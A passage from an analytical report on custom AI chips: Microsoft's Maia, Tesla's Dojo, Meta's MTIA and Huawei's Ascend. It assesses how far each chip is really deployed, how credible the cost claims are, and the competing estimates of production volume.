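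Microsoft's chip is competitive on peak specifications. Microsoft's table compares it with Google's Ironwood and Amazon's Trainium3, but not with any Nvidia chip.

Microsoft's headline claim was "30% better performance per dollar than the latest generation hardware in our fleet". It did not name that hardware, the model it ran or the response time it required. It also did not say which costs it counted or whether they included designing the chip, so nobody outside the company can repeat the comparison. The baseline may also change, because a cloud company's latest hardware changes from month to month, yet Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, gave investors the same 30% figure in July.

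The figure grew as others repeated it. On the July call, Nadella claimed that Maia 200 delivers 30 per cent better performance per dollar and 40 per cent better performance per watt when it runs Microsoft's own MAI models (Microsoft, 2026). The Information reported that Microsoft had told investors the chips were 30 to 40 per cent cheaper to operate than cutting-edge Nvidia chips. If that range comes from Nadella's two figures, it combines a cost measure with a power measure. A chip that does 30 per cent more work per dollar does the same work for 1 ÷ 1.3, or 77 per cent, of the cost, so the saving is 23 per cent.

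### Where Maia 200 runs

In January, Microsoft wrote that Maia 200 "is deployed" in its US Central region near Des Moines, Iowa, and that a region near Phoenix, Arizona, would come next. Nadella posted the same day that the chip was "now online in Azure" (reproduced in The Tech Outlook's *Microsoft introduces its latest AI inference accelerator, Maia 200, in Azure*, 2026). Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s Latest AI Chip to Reduce Reliance on Nvidia* (2026) more cautiously described the chip as "making its way" to Iowa and added that it was unclear when cloud customers could use it.

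Microsoft described all of Maia 200's workloads in the future tense. The chip "will serve" several models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, for Microsoft 365 Copilot and for Foundry, its service for companies building on AI models. Microsoft's Superintelligence team "will use" it to generate synthetic training data and for reinforcement learning, which can keep an inference chip busy all day without it processing any user prompts.

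Some news outlets reported these plans as facts. TechRadar's *Microsoft unveils Maia 200, its 'powerhouse' accelerator* said Microsoft was "already using" the chip for Foundry and Microsoft 365 Copilot, and IT Brief New Zealand reported that it was running in production in Iowa. In October, Microsoft's cloud chief, Scott Guthrie, said that Maia 200 was serving production workloads including Copilot, and that GitHub Copilot and Foundry would follow by the end of 2026, according to Times of Oman's *Microsoft to scale in-house AI chips to multi-gigawatt deployments from 2027* (2026). TechRadar's claim about Foundry was therefore more than eight months early. GitHub Copilot had been listed as a workload for Maia 100 three years before Guthrie's statement.

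The evidence of use improved over the year. In July Microsoft said that Maia 200 was "now supporting both OpenAI and MAI models". The Information, whose coverage of the programme has not usually been favourable, also reported that Microsoft used the chip to run both kinds of model, though most of the Copilot software still ran on Nvidia chips. Together with Guthrie's statement in October, these reports put Maia 200 at stage six.

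Maia 200 spread slowly. In June Nadella said that two datacenters were using it and that more would follow, some of them abroad. The Information cites a person with knowledge of the matter who said that the chip was still in two datacenters at the end of July, both in the United States. This doesn't confirm that Phoenix had started using the chip, because a cloud region contains several datacenters and both could have been in Iowa. Times of Oman reports that Microsoft was deploying the chip in the United States, Europe and Australia by October, but the article doesn't include the cities or the number of sites.

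Microsoft has named no outside customer for Maia. On the July call, Nadella listed six outside companies whose work ran on Cobalt, another Microsoft chip, and said he expected its newest version to be in more than 25 datacenters by the end of the month. He gave no customers or number of sites for Maia. Since Microsoft published these details for Cobalt, it probably has no flattering ones to report for Maia.

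### How many there are

The only public estimate of volume comes from The Information, which reported in August that Microsoft had produced tens of thousands of Maia 200 chips. It described a planned order for 300,000 next-generation chips as roughly ten times larger, which suggests Microsoft had made perhaps 30,000. At their rated power, 30,000 chips would draw about 23 megawatts, whereas Microsoft says it added a gigawatt of datacenter capacity in the second quarter of 2026. Their computing power would equal that of about 75,000 H100s, roughly a tenth of what Amazon received in Trainium2 chips during 2025.

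Andrew Wall, who runs the Maia programme, replied that Microsoft doesn't share production volumes but that "the figures reported don't reflect the scale of our program". He didn't say which figures were wrong, or by how much. The rest of his reply was about future deployments measured in gigawatts, so he may have been disputing the reported plans for 2027 rather than the count of chips already made.

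If the estimate is about right, Maia 200 had probably not paid for itself by August. By the break-even formula used earlier, Microsoft would need about 51,000 chips to recover a design cost of $1 billion. This assumes that a Maia 200 costs as much as an Ironwood and does 90 per cent of a B200's work.

Microsoft plans to deploy the successor, Maia 300, on a larger scale. In August, *Microsoft Plans Maia 300 AI Chip Push Against Nvidia* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported, like The Information, that Microsoft was seeking capacity at TSMC for more than 300,000 chips in 2027. Two months later Microsoft announced the chip and said it would deploy potentially more than a million the next year (Reuters, *Microsoft plans huge deployment of its own AI chips*, 2026). The Information had already reported that Microsoft wanted over a million but might not get the components or the manufacturing capacity, which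 may be why the announcement includes the word "potentially".

Microsoft also spoke of "multi-gigawatt deployments" starting in 2027, and the two statements are consistent with each other. A Maia 300 rack holds 96 chips and uses about 167 kilowatts, or 1.74 kilowatts per chip. A million chips would therefore draw about 1.7 gigawatts, and two gigawatts of racks would need 1.15 million chips. An order of 300,000 would draw only half a gigawatt. The October plan thus requires at least three times the capacity that Microsoft was reportedly negotiating for in August. For comparison, The Information cites Morgan Stanley estimates that Google planned to make 5 million TPUs in 2027.

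The performance claim for Maia 300 is as hard to check as the one for Maia 200. Microsoft promises about 40 per cent more tokens per watt than "leading GPU-based systems" without naming the systems. InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026) reports that practitioners have questioned the measure. Tokens per watt depends heavily on how the owner runs the machine. Batching more users' requests together usually raises it but makes each user wait longer.

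### Dojo: installed, then abandoned

Tesla's Dojo failed at a later stage than Maia 100. Tesla built Dojo to train its driving software on video, so it never served users' requests. Tesla unveiled the chip in August 2021. In June 2023 its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on X that Dojo had been online and running useful tasks for a few months.

In July 2024 Musk expected the first version of Tesla's Dojo to provide the computing power of about 8,000 Nvidia H100s by the end of the year. Tesla then finished Cortex, a training cluster of about 50,000 H100s in Texas, so even if Dojo met that target, it had less than a sixth of Cortex's computing power.

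In July 2025 Musk told investors that Dojo 2 would operate at scale the following year, with the equivalent of around 100,000 H100s. About two weeks later Tesla closed the project and broke up the team. Musk called Dojo 2 "an evolutionary dead end" and said Tesla's plans had converged on AI6, a chip for its cars and robots that could also do training if Tesla put many of them on one board. He saw little sense in developing two different designs. In January 2026 he announced that Tesla would restart work on Dojo 3 because the design of AI5, the chip before AI6, was in good shape. He later said that Dojo 3 would be for computing in space. A decision to resume design work comes before the first stage of the ladder.

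Tesla built Dojo machines and, by Musk's account, they did real work, which is more than the evidence supports for Maia 100. But neither the machines nor their reported use helped anyone predict what Tesla would do next. Statements about current use and statements about next year need to be assessed separately, even when the same person makes both in the same call.

### Reading the wording

The table places the main phrases on the deployment ladder. The last column gives something that could be true without making the statement false.

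| Wording | Chip and date | Stage it supports | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| "designed to run" OpenAI models, Bing and others | Maia 100, November 2023 | None | The chip never runs any of them |
| "will start to roll out early next year" | Maia 100, November 2023 | None; a plan for stages 4 and 5 | The plan shrinks or slips |
| "initial servers" online | Maia 100 and Cobalt, November 2023 | 5, for at least one of the two chips | All the servers are Cobalt |
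| "previewing the Maia SDK" | Maia 200, January 2026 | None | Developers use only a simulator |
| "is deployed" near Des Moines | Maia 200, January 2026 | 4, probably 5 | The racks run only tests |
| "will serve" GPT-5.2 | Maia 200, January 2026 | None; a plan for stage 6 | GPT-5.2 is out of date before it happens |
| "now supporting" OpenAI and MAI models | Maia 200, July 2026 | Probably 6 | The models generate training data, not answers for users |
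| Serving production workloads, including Copilot | Maia 200, October 2026 | 6 | Nearly all of Copilot runs on Nvidia chips |
| Primary inference system for Microsoft's products | Maia family, from 2027 | None; a plan for stage 7 | The primary system carries well under half the work |
| Online and running useful tasks | Dojo, June 2023 | The training equivalent of 6 | The tasks are small |

"In preview" is easy to misread because it can refer to a chip's software or to the hardware itself. In January Microsoft offered developers, start-ups and academics a preview of the Maia SDK, the software kit for programming the chip. The kit includes a simulator and a cost calculator, so someone could join the preview without ever using a Maia 200. When Amazon puts a Trainium system in preview, by contrast, selected customers can use the hardware.

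"Deployed" is the vaguest of these words, because it can cover chips that have been delivered but have not started work. Microsoft measures the time between those two points, roughly stage four to stage six, and calls it "dock-to-live" time. In July, Nadella reported that the company had cut this time by nearly half over a year for new GPUs in its largest regions. He did not give the number of days, and the figure covered only GPUs. The same figure for Maia, with a date, would settle what "deployed" meant in January.

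The easiest statements to check in this history included a place, a number or a deadline. Because Nadella had said two datacenters, a reporter could ask an insider a month later whether it was still two. Guthrie's promise for GitHub Copilot and Foundry names the products and a date, so readers can check in 2027 whether Microsoft has confirmed it. Naming a region narrows the search, but satellite images of Iowa can't show which chips are inside a datacenter, and Copilot users can't see which chip is processing their requests.

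An outside customer would make the biggest difference, because it could run its own models on Maia and compare the bill with Nvidia's. By August 2026, Anthropic had been in talks with Microsoft for months about using the chips. Anthropic already runs Claude on TPUs and Trainium, so it could judge the 30 per cent claim better than almost anyone outside Microsoft.

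## Meta's MTIA: evidence on a chip used only in-house

Meta uses its own chip, the Meta Training and Inference Accelerator (MTIA), to help rank posts, videos and advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Nobody outside the company can rent one and time a model on it, as Amazon's customers can with Trainium. Users see only a feed, which looks the same whether Meta ranked it on an MTIA or a GPU. Even a visitor to the datacenter might not notice the difference, because Meta builds its MTIA and GPU servers on the same platform. Most of what outsiders know comes from Meta's engineers and from one payment that Meta had to disclose for reasons unrelated to chips.

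### The second-generation chip

*Meta's Second Generation AI Chip* (Coburn, Tang et al., 2025), a paper for ISCA, a leading computer architecture conference, gives the fullest account of MTIA. It describes MTIA 2i, which Meta designed to run recommendation models. These models made up most of Meta's inference at the time.

Recommendation works in stages. A retrieval model narrows millions of candidate posts or advertisements to between 10,000 and 100,000, an early-stage ranking model cuts those to a few hundred, and a late-stage model ranks the ones that remain. Retrieval takes 1 million to 10 million operations per candidate, and late-stage ranking takes up to 2 billion. Embeddings, which are large tables with a row of numbers for each post or other item, make up about 90 per cent of each model's size. Each request requires only some of the rows, so the chip needs a lot of memory but rarely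 has to read all of it.

MTIA 2i uses 64 to 128 gigabytes of LPDDR, a kind of memory common in phones, instead of high-bandwidth memory, which is more expensive. It reads the LPDDR at only 205 gigabytes a second, but it also has 256 megabytes of SRAM, which it reads at 2,700 gigabytes a second. The chip uses at most 85 watts. Meta puts 24 of them in a server, which does about as much work as Meta's eight-GPU server.

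This design is a poor fit for language models. Coburn and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, a model with 7 billion weights. If each weight takes two bytes, the chip has to read 14 gigabytes for every token:

14 GB ÷ 204.8 GB/s ≈ 0.068 seconds per token

Meta's limit was 0.06 seconds. In the tests, prefill was fast enough and decode was too slow, as the calculation predicts.

### Fitting the models to the chip

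Meta's engineers changed their models to suit the chip. One of these models was among the company's top five recommendation models and brought in a significant share of its advertising revenue. In the first tests on MTIA 2i, it delivered half as much work per dollar as on GPUs, and eight months later it delivered 1.8 times as much as on GPUs, or 1.7 times according to a chart in the same paper. Over the same months, other engineers improved the model's rankings, and the operations it needed per candidate rose from 140 million to 940 million.

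Much of the gain came from keeping data in the SRAM. One proposed change to the model would have tripled the inputs to its main part, making the intermediate results too large for the SRAM and cutting throughput by 90 per cent. The engineers rejected it and instead added two small layers, which improved the rankings by a similar amount. They also combined hundreds of small operations into larger ones, and merged two kinds of table lookup into one job so that the chip spent less time idle.

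These changes are indirect evidence that Meta relied on the chip, because a company is unlikely to reject changes to one of its most profitable models for the sake of a small trial.

Meta left some of MTIA 2i's hardware largely unused. The chip can do 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, but Meta kept most of its models at 16 bits. Converting between the two formats cut the speedup on large layers from 2 times to about 1.6 times, and whole models often ran only a few per cent faster. The chip can also double its speed by skipping zeros in the weights, but this made the recommendations worse. An outsider who judged the chip by its published peak speed would therefore overestimate its speed in practice.

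### Problems in production

LPDDR has no built-in error correction, and Meta had hoped not to need any. Its engineers found memory errors on 24 per cent of a first sample of 1,700 servers, usually on one card per server. A single wrong bit could ruin a model's output. The teams that run Meta's products can detect a drop in advertising revenue caused by bad rankings, but so many errors would have overwhelmed those teams. Meta turned on error correction in the chip's memory controller, which reduced throughput by 10 to 15 per cent.

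In 2024, a design fault caused some servers to lose contact with a chip under full load. This happened to about 1 per cent of servers in a stress test and about 0.1 per cent of production servers running certain models. The chip's control processor was waiting for data from the host server's memory, but that data was queued behind transfers that were waiting for the control processor. Meta fixed the deadlock with new firmware, the low-level software on the chip, which moved the data into the chip's own SRAM. Meta released 23 firmware updates across its fleet that year, compared with one or two a year for GPUs from outside suppliers.

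Meta also had some welcome surprises. After testing about 3,000 chips, it raised the clock speed from 1.1 to 1.35 gigahertz, which increased throughput by 5 to 20 per cent. After six months in production, it also cut each rack's power budget by nearly 40 per cent. An analyst who had used the original budget to estimate how many chips a building's power could support would have counted only about 60 per cent of them.

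### The 44 per cent saving

Coburn and colleagues report that MTIA 2i lowered total cost of ownership by an average of 44 per cent compared with GPUs, for the models Meta had put into production. SemiAnalysis's estimate for Google's Ironwood is also 44 per cent, but the two figures are unrelated.

The paper also charts results for nine production models. MTIA did 1.33 to 2.1 times as much work per dollar as GPUs, a saving of 25 to 52 per cent. The simple average of the nine savings is 39 per cent, so the 44 per cent figure probably gives more weight to the models that use the most chips, or includes other models. Work per watt averaged almost exactly the same as on GPUs, and was lower for four of the nine models. Nearly all the saving must therefore come from cheaper hardware, not from lower electricity bills.

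The comparison is weakest in its baseline, because Coburn and colleagues don't name the GPU, its maker or its generation. They also don't break down the costs or say whether these include designing the chip. The average leaves out models that Meta kept on GPUs because they did not suit MTIA. The measurements for the most closely studied model date from 2024, so a newer GPU could shrink the saving.

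The comparison is still much more informative than Microsoft's claim of 30 per cent for Maia 200. Meta split live traffic between MTIA and GPU servers in the same regions and compared advertising revenue, response times and errors as well as speed. The results include the loss from error correction. The chip's advantage was 5 to 90 per cent greater in production than in tests with recorded traffic, partly because Meta has to keep spare capacity for busy periods and a small idle chip wastes less than a large one.

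The 44 per cent saving can go into the earlier break-even calculation. Three MTIA chips do about the work of one GPU. If a GPU costs $50,000 over its life, including power and housing, replacing it with three MTIA chips saves $22,000, or about $7,300 per chip. Meta would then recover a design cost of $1 billion after about 136,000 chips, provided that the 44 per cent doesn't already account for it.

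### What the paper proves about scale

A conference paper alone doesn't show that a chip is in wide use. Meta presented the first MTIA at the same conference in 2023, but TechInsights' *Meta AI Chip Targeted Recommenders* reports that Meta had decided not to use it widely. The chip did well on small recommendation models but did worse than its rivals on large ones. Coburn and colleagues themselves call it experimental.

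The second paper is stronger evidence because it contains data that only a large fleet could produce. If all 1,700 servers in the memory study had their full 24 chips, Meta had at least 40,800. Meta took the sample early, while it was still adding servers, so the total was probably well above that. Meta also had little reason to invent a memory fault in a quarter of its servers or to admit that the chip can't run language models properly.

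All the authors worked for Meta, and the conference's reviewers could check the paper's reasoning but could not count Meta's servers. The paper is strong evidence that MTIA 2i is at stage six of the deployment ladder, serving real requests. It doesn't show that the chip has reached stage seven, because it gives no upper limit on the number of chips and no share of Meta's inference.

### A payment to a director's company

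Meta's legal disclosures provide a more independent clue. Broadcom is Meta's design partner for MTIA, and its chief executive, Hock Tan, sat on Meta's board. To expose conflicts of interest, US securities rules require a company to disclose any transaction above $120,000 in which one of its directors has a material interest. Meta (2026) therefore reported its payments to Broadcom in its April proxy statement, the document it sends shareholders before their annual meeting.

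Meta paid Broadcom about $2.3 billion in 2025, 2.3 times the about $987 million it paid in 2024. This increase is consistent with Meta rapidly expanding its chip programme.

The payments can't be converted into a reliable number of chips. They cover "component products", bought directly and indirectly, as well as design, development and engineering, and the filing doesn't list these amounts separately. The components may include networking chips, and some of the engineering was probably for chips that Meta would not receive until 2026 or later. The payments could also exclude part of the cost of MTIA, for instance, if Meta pays some manufacturers itself.

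The table shows how much the chip count depends on two unknowns: the share of the $2.3 billion spent on finished MTIA chips and the price per chip. The prices are illustrative. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that Google paid $2,700 for a TPU v5e, which has more expensive memory than MTIA 2i.

| Part of the payments spent on MTIA chips | Chips at $1,500 each | Chips at $3,000 each |
|---|---|---|
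| 25% | 380,000 | 190,000 |
| 50% | 770,000 | 380,000 |
| 75% | 1,150,000 | 575,000 |

The results differ by a factor of six, while the same kind of calculation gives Google's TPU count to within a factor of about two. If Meta was already buying the next generation, which does use high-bandwidth memory, the average price would have been higher and the count lower.

The payment is more useful as a check on the TPU estimate. If Google accounted for 90 per cent of Broadcom's roughly $13 billion of accelerator revenue in 2025, all other customers together accounted for only $1.3 billion, which is $1 billion less than Meta paid. Either much of Meta's money went to networking and engineering, or Google's share was lower. If Meta's whole payment was for accelerators, Google's share was at most 82 per cent.

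This source of evidence will soon disappear. Tan left the board at the annual meeting on 27 May 2026, according to Quartr's *Meta Platforms (META) AGM 2026 summary* (2026). *Hock Tan Leaves Meta Board As It Extends Custom AI Chips Deal* reports that he became an adviser on Meta's chip strategy. The 2027 proxy statement will probably still have to cover at least the months when he was a director. After that, Meta will no longer have this reason to publish the figure, while its spending on MTIA is set to grow.

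### "Hundreds of thousands" of chips

Meta gave its only public count in March 2026, when *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* announced that the company had deployed "hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips in production". The post also describes Meta's tools for operating hundreds of thousands of chips in production, so the figure seems to cover working machines and not just deliveries. The wording is therefore clearer than Amazon's "landed", but the count is much less precise, since it could mean 200,000 or 900,000. Either number would fit the paper and the payments to Broadcom.

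Meta's MTIA fleet is small in computing power. At peak 8-bit speed, one MTIA 2i equals about 0.18 of an H100, so 200,000 to 900,000 of them equal roughly 36,000 to 160,000 H100s. Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2 chips equal about 930,000 H100s. This comparison understates Meta's chips somewhat, because three of them match one of Meta's GPUs on the work they do. Even 900,000 chips would use at most 77 megawatts, not counting their host servers, which is too little to stand out in satellite images of a company whose datacenters draw several gigawatts.

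### The 2026 roadmap and "Iris"

In the same post, Meta renamed the first two generations MTIA 100 and MTIA 200 and announced four more. The MTIA 300 is for training recommendation models, the 400 adds support for generative AI, and the 450 and 500 are designed mainly for generative inference. All four use high-bandwidth memory, which removes the bottleneck that made MTIA 2i too slow for language models. Meta advertises a 25-fold increase in computing speed from the 300 to the 500, but this compares 8-bit arithmetic on the 300 with 4-bit arithmetic on the 500. Memory speed, which matters more for decode, increases 4.5-fold.

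Meta (2026) reported in August that the MTIA 300 has 12 network connections inside its package, so data can travel between chips without passing through the host server. This suits training, where chips constantly exchange results.

In July, The News International's *Meta to roll out custom AI chips in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report on an internal memo about a chip code-named Iris. Meta planned to start making it in September. In *报道：Meta自研AI芯片“Iris”计划9月量产，2027年算力拟翻倍至14吉瓦*, a Chinese account of the same report, 李 writes that the key tests took only six weeks and found no major problems. Wang (2026) adds in *Meta readies Iris chip, locks in supply for push to 14 gigawatts* that Meta was securing long-term supplies of memory, storage and optical equipment.

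Iris is one of the four chips announced in March, but it is unclear from the reports which one. 李 calls it the fourth generation, which would make it the MTIA 400 if the count starts with the first chip. The timing fits the MTIA 450 better, because Meta had already finished testing the 400 in March, and production in September would suit the 450's planned mass deployment in early 2027. There seems to have been no public confirmation since the memo that production began.

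The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Chip | Main purpose | Best evidence | Stage it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTIA 100 | Recommendation inference | Meta calls it experimental; TechInsights reports no wide use | 6 at most, in small numbers |
| MTIA 200 (MTIA 2i) | Recommendation inference | The 2025 paper; most of the "hundreds of thousands" | 6, in large numbers |
| MTIA 300 | Recommendation training | "In production" in March 2026 | The training equivalent of 6; number unknown |
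| MTIA 400 | Generative AI and recommendation | Laboratory tests finished by March 2026 | 2; later stages likely but unconfirmed |
| MTIA 450 | Generative inference | Mass deployment planned for early 2027 | 2 if it is Iris, possibly 3 |
| MTIA 500 | Generative inference | Mass deployment planned for 2027 | None |

Meta has therefore shipped at least three generations of MTIA, but the only one known to be used for inference in large numbers can't serve a language model fast enough. Meta has tested MTIA with Llama models, but that isn't evidence that its AI assistant runs on MTIA. In October 2026, *Explaining MTIA* (Rijo, 2026) still described the family as built for the ranking models behind Meta's advertisements and feeds.

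The clearest case of a retreat is the first MTIA, as described by TechInsights. According to 李, the programme also changed direction several times in its first five years. With a new chip on the roadmap every six months, Meta could skip one without announcing a cancellation, so the four named chips shouldn't be counted as four future deployments.

A contract makes Meta's plans for the later chips more credible. In April, Bloomberg's *Meta, Broadcom Deepen Ties on Chips; Tan Departs Meta Board* (2026) reported that Meta had committed to more than a gigawatt of custom chips from Broadcom, as the first part of a larger rollout. The agreement runs until 2029. Broadcom said that the new chips would be the first custom AI chips made with a 2-nanometre process, according to The Next Web (2026). The number of chips can't be worked out from the gigawatt figure alone, because power draw varies widely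 between models, and the planned MTIA 500 draws 20 times as much as MTIA 2i. The contract shows that Meta intends to buy the chips but isn't evidence of what it has received.

### Chips from other suppliers

Meta always planned to run only some of its work on MTIA. When it announced the Broadcom agreement, Meta (2026) described a "portfolio approach" in which it matches each kind of work to the chip that does it best for the money. Coburn and colleagues had already taken the same view of MTIA 2i, and did not want to stretch the design to cover every model when Meta could buy GPUs for the rest.

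By the end of 2026, Meta had agreed to buy millions of Nvidia chips and was running some of its models on Google's TPUs. Meta (2026) also listed AMD among the suppliers of the hardware behind its recommendations and AI assistants, and *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) describes how the company trains models on AMD's GPUs. According to 李, Meta complained in the July memo that deploying the latest GPUs at its scale was very difficult and had slowed it down. Having several suppliers reduces the risk of such delays and, as with other buyers, gives Meta more bargaining power.

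Using several types of chip adds software work, because each type needs its own kernels, the small programs that carry out operations such as multiplying matrices. Meta now uses AI agents to write some of these kernels. *Triton for MTIA* (2026), a paper on programming MTIA 2i, names the mix of in-house and purchased hardware as a reason custom chips are hard to program.

MTIA's share of the work is also hard to determine from outside because Meta can run the same recommendation model on GPUs and MTIA at once and move live traffic between them. The share could change in an afternoon without any purchase, delivery or building work for outsiders to notice. Purchased chips are easier to trace because their makers want the publicity. Google announced that its TPUs were running in Meta's datacenters, and Nvidia and AMD have the same incentive. Broadcom is the only other company with a reason to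 publicize MTIA, and it knows how many chips it has sold but not what Meta does with them.

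## Huawei's Ascend: physical inspection and conflicting production counts

Huawei, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment that also runs a cloud service, uses its Ascend accelerators itself and sells them to other companies. Outsiders can therefore take an Ascend apart, which is much harder with a chip like MTIA that stays in its owner's datacenters. Laboratories have identified the makers of the main parts. The number of Ascends produced is still disputed, with estimates for 2025 ranging from 200,000 to about 800,000.

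Huawei builds accelerators mainly because it and its customers can't freely buy Nvidia's. American export rules have limited Chinese firms' access to high-end chips and chipmaking equipment since 2019, according to TahawulTech. Price alone would rarely justify buying an Ascend. Epoch AI compares Huawei's newest design, the Ascend 950DT, at an assumed $20,000, with Nvidia's B300, at about $40,000. The Ascend offers less than a third of the B300's 4-bit arithmetic per dollar, though about the same memory speed per dollar. Ascend prices have also risen as they would in a shortage. According to TrendForce, the price of the older 910C board rose from around 90,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to more than 110,000 by September, even though a newer Ascend was on sale by then.

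### How a teardown works

A laboratory first obtains a chip, for example by buying a card or server that contains one. It X-rays the package to locate the dies and memory stacks, then opens it. Technicians cut through a part and examine the cross-section under an electron microscope, or strip the die one layer at a time. TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* describes using these methods on a memory stack from an Nvidia accelerator. Even a high-level teardown may take weeks, according to TechInsights' *Industry-Leading Reverse Engineering*.

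Each foundry's process has its own wire spacing, materials and sequence of metal layers, so an analyst can identify a die's manufacturer by comparing it with dies of known origin. SemiAnalysis opened a teardown laboratory in 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that the lab's first published result was a measurement of 32.5 nanometres for the narrowest wire spacing on a Huawei phone chip made with SMIC's latest process. Analysts can use that measurement to recognise other dies from the same process.

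Packages can also carry a date code, which gives the week of packaging. TechInsights' *Huawei Qingyun L540 Laptop* covers a laptop processor that some people thought SMIC had made. It was packaged in week 35 of 2020, and its metal layers matched those of an earlier Huawei chip made by TSMC, so the laptop was not evidence of what Chinese factories could make. A recent date code on an Ascend would not show that its dies were recent, because they may have been stored for years before packaging.

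### What was inside the Ascend

Early reports named SMIC as the maker of the Ascend 910B. Tom's Hardware gave the chip's die area as about 666 square millimetres, compared with 456 for the original Ascend 910, which TSMC had made. The difference in size showed that Huawei had a new design, but many people also assumed that the new chip was made in China. The Japan Times (2024) reported in October that TechInsights had taken a 910B apart and found a TSMC chip inside. TechInsights told TSMC before publishing, and TSMC notified the US Commerce Department of a possible breach of export rules.

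Inspections of the next model, the 910C, gave a similar result. TechInsights (2025) announced in August that it had received one and finished its first analyses. In October, Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that TechInsights had found TSMC dies in multiple samples, along with older-generation high-bandwidth memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. According to Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C*, TSMC replied that the die was the one TechInsights had analysed a year before, not a newer one. If so, Huawei was probably using up old stock. SemiAnalysis, as quoted by TechPowerUp, says Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company, Sophgo.

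SemiAnalysis also says that every 910B and 910C obtained by the US government, TechInsights and others had TSMC dies. How much this proves depends on the number of samples. If SMIC made the dies for a share s of all Ascends, the chance that n random samples all contain TSMC dies is:

(1 − s)ⁿ

With three samples, that chance stays above 5 per cent until s reaches 63 per cent, and with ten, until s reaches 26 per cent. Laboratories also don't get random samples, since several chips may come from the same early shipment. TSMC dies were evidently common, but SMIC could still have made a sizeable minority of the dies.

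A teardown proves that at least one such chip exists and shows how Huawei built it. It can't show how many others exist or whether any are serving requests. On the deployment ladder, a single unit establishes stage two, and several units from different buyers make stages three and four likely. Inspection does help with counting, because it shows that each 910B package holds one processor die and each 910C package holds two.

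### The competing counts

Epoch AI collected estimates from the Financial Times, the Chinese news site 36kr, the research firm Bernstein, Bloomberg, the Commerce Department and SemiAnalysis. TrendForce reports the Financial Times' figures for Huawei's 2025 plans, and *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) gives SemiAnalysis's totals. The last column of the table converts packages into dies.

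| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Processor dies in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Times | 200,000 910B, no 910C | 300,000 910B and 100,000 910C (plan) | 500,000 |
| 36kr | about 400,000 910B | none | n/a |
| Bernstein | 450,000 910B | 350,000 of each | 1.05 million |
| SemiAnalysis | 507,000, mostly 910B | 152,000 910B and 653,000 910C | 1.46 million |
| Bloomberg | none | about 300,000 910C | 600,000 for the 910C alone |
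| US Commerce Department | none | at most 200,000, model not stated | 200,000–400,000 |
| Epoch AI's choice | 400,000 910B and 50,000 910C | 200,000 910B and 600,000 910C | 1.4 million |

Epoch AI adopted SemiAnalysis's higher figure for the 910C because SemiAnalysis published far more detail than the other sources, so Epoch AI's figure does not independently confirm it. Most of the 2025 figures are plans or forecasts made before the year ended.

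The gap between the estimates depends on whether one counts packages or dies. SemiAnalysis's 2025 total is 15 per cent above Bernstein's in packages but 39 per cent above it in dies, because SemiAnalysis expects more of the two-die 910C. SemiAnalysis says that TSMC's 2.9 million dies were enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs, so reading "2.9 million" as a number of chips would overstate the total by more than half.

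Huawei, which is not publicly listed, has not published unit production or sales figures for the Ascend, but some other Chinese accelerator sales are public. Cambricon, a smaller rival listed in Shanghai, reported in its 2025 annual report that it had produced 127,673 units and sold 117,436.

### What the Commerce Department counted

The 200,000 figure comes from Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, who told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei's "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000". Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reported this as "just 200,000", which turns an upper limit into an estimate. Kessler didn't specify in that sentence who made the dies in the chips.

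The 200,000 figure most plausibly refers to Ascends with Chinese dies and foreign memory. A letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick describes it as what Huawei could "indigenously manufacture", which may exclude Ascends with TSMC dies. The teardowns suggest that these make up a large share of Ascends. Epoch AI also suspects that the Commerce Department counted only all-Chinese production. But the department can hardly have required every part to be Chinese, because CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was still producing very little high-bandwidth memory at the start of 2026. A count of entirely Chinese Ascends in 2025 would therefore have been far below 200,000.

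The definition doesn't fully resolve the disagreement, because Patel and colleagues reject the 200,000 figure outright. They expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, more than Huawei had the memory to finish. Each side also has a stake in the answer. Commerce administers the export controls and would like them to be working, although Kessler warned Congress against a false sense of security. SemiAnalysis wants tighter controls on memory, and a large stock of foreign parts strengthens its case.

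### Yield and the foreign stockpile

Estimates of SMIC's output depend heavily on yield, the fraction of dies that work. A standard wafer has room for about 80 dies the size of the 910B's. If SMIC gave Huawei 2,000 wafers a month, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would print about 1.9 million dies a year. At two dies per 910C, that would make about 190,000 chips at a 20 per cent yield and 380,000 at 40 per cent, before any packaging losses. The Financial Times, as relayed by TrendForce, reported that Huawei's yield had risen from 20 to nearly 40 per cent within a year, so an analyst using the older figure would estimate about half as many chips.

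The number of wafers is just as uncertain. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. If Ascend used 2,000 of those, it would take up less than 5 per cent of the total. SMIC could double Ascend production by reassigning a few per cent of its lines from phone processors, and outsiders would have trouble noticing.

Yield at SMIC doesn't affect dies that TSMC had already made. SemiAnalysis's counts for the two years require about 2 million dies in finished chips, but some dies are lost in packaging. TrendForce relays an estimate from CSIS, a Washington think tank, that about 75 per cent of 910Cs "have completed" advanced packaging, which seems to mean they survived it. At that rate, Huawei needed about 2.7 million dies, and the 2.9 million from TSMC would cover that without any from SMIC. Huawei could therefore have shipped 800,000 Ascends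 in 2025 even if it could make no more than 200,000 from Chinese dies.

CSIS estimates a smaller stockpile, just over 2 million dies. SMIC would then have had to supply up to 700,000 dies over the two years. This is harder to reconcile with the Commerce figure, but not impossible, because that figure is vague.

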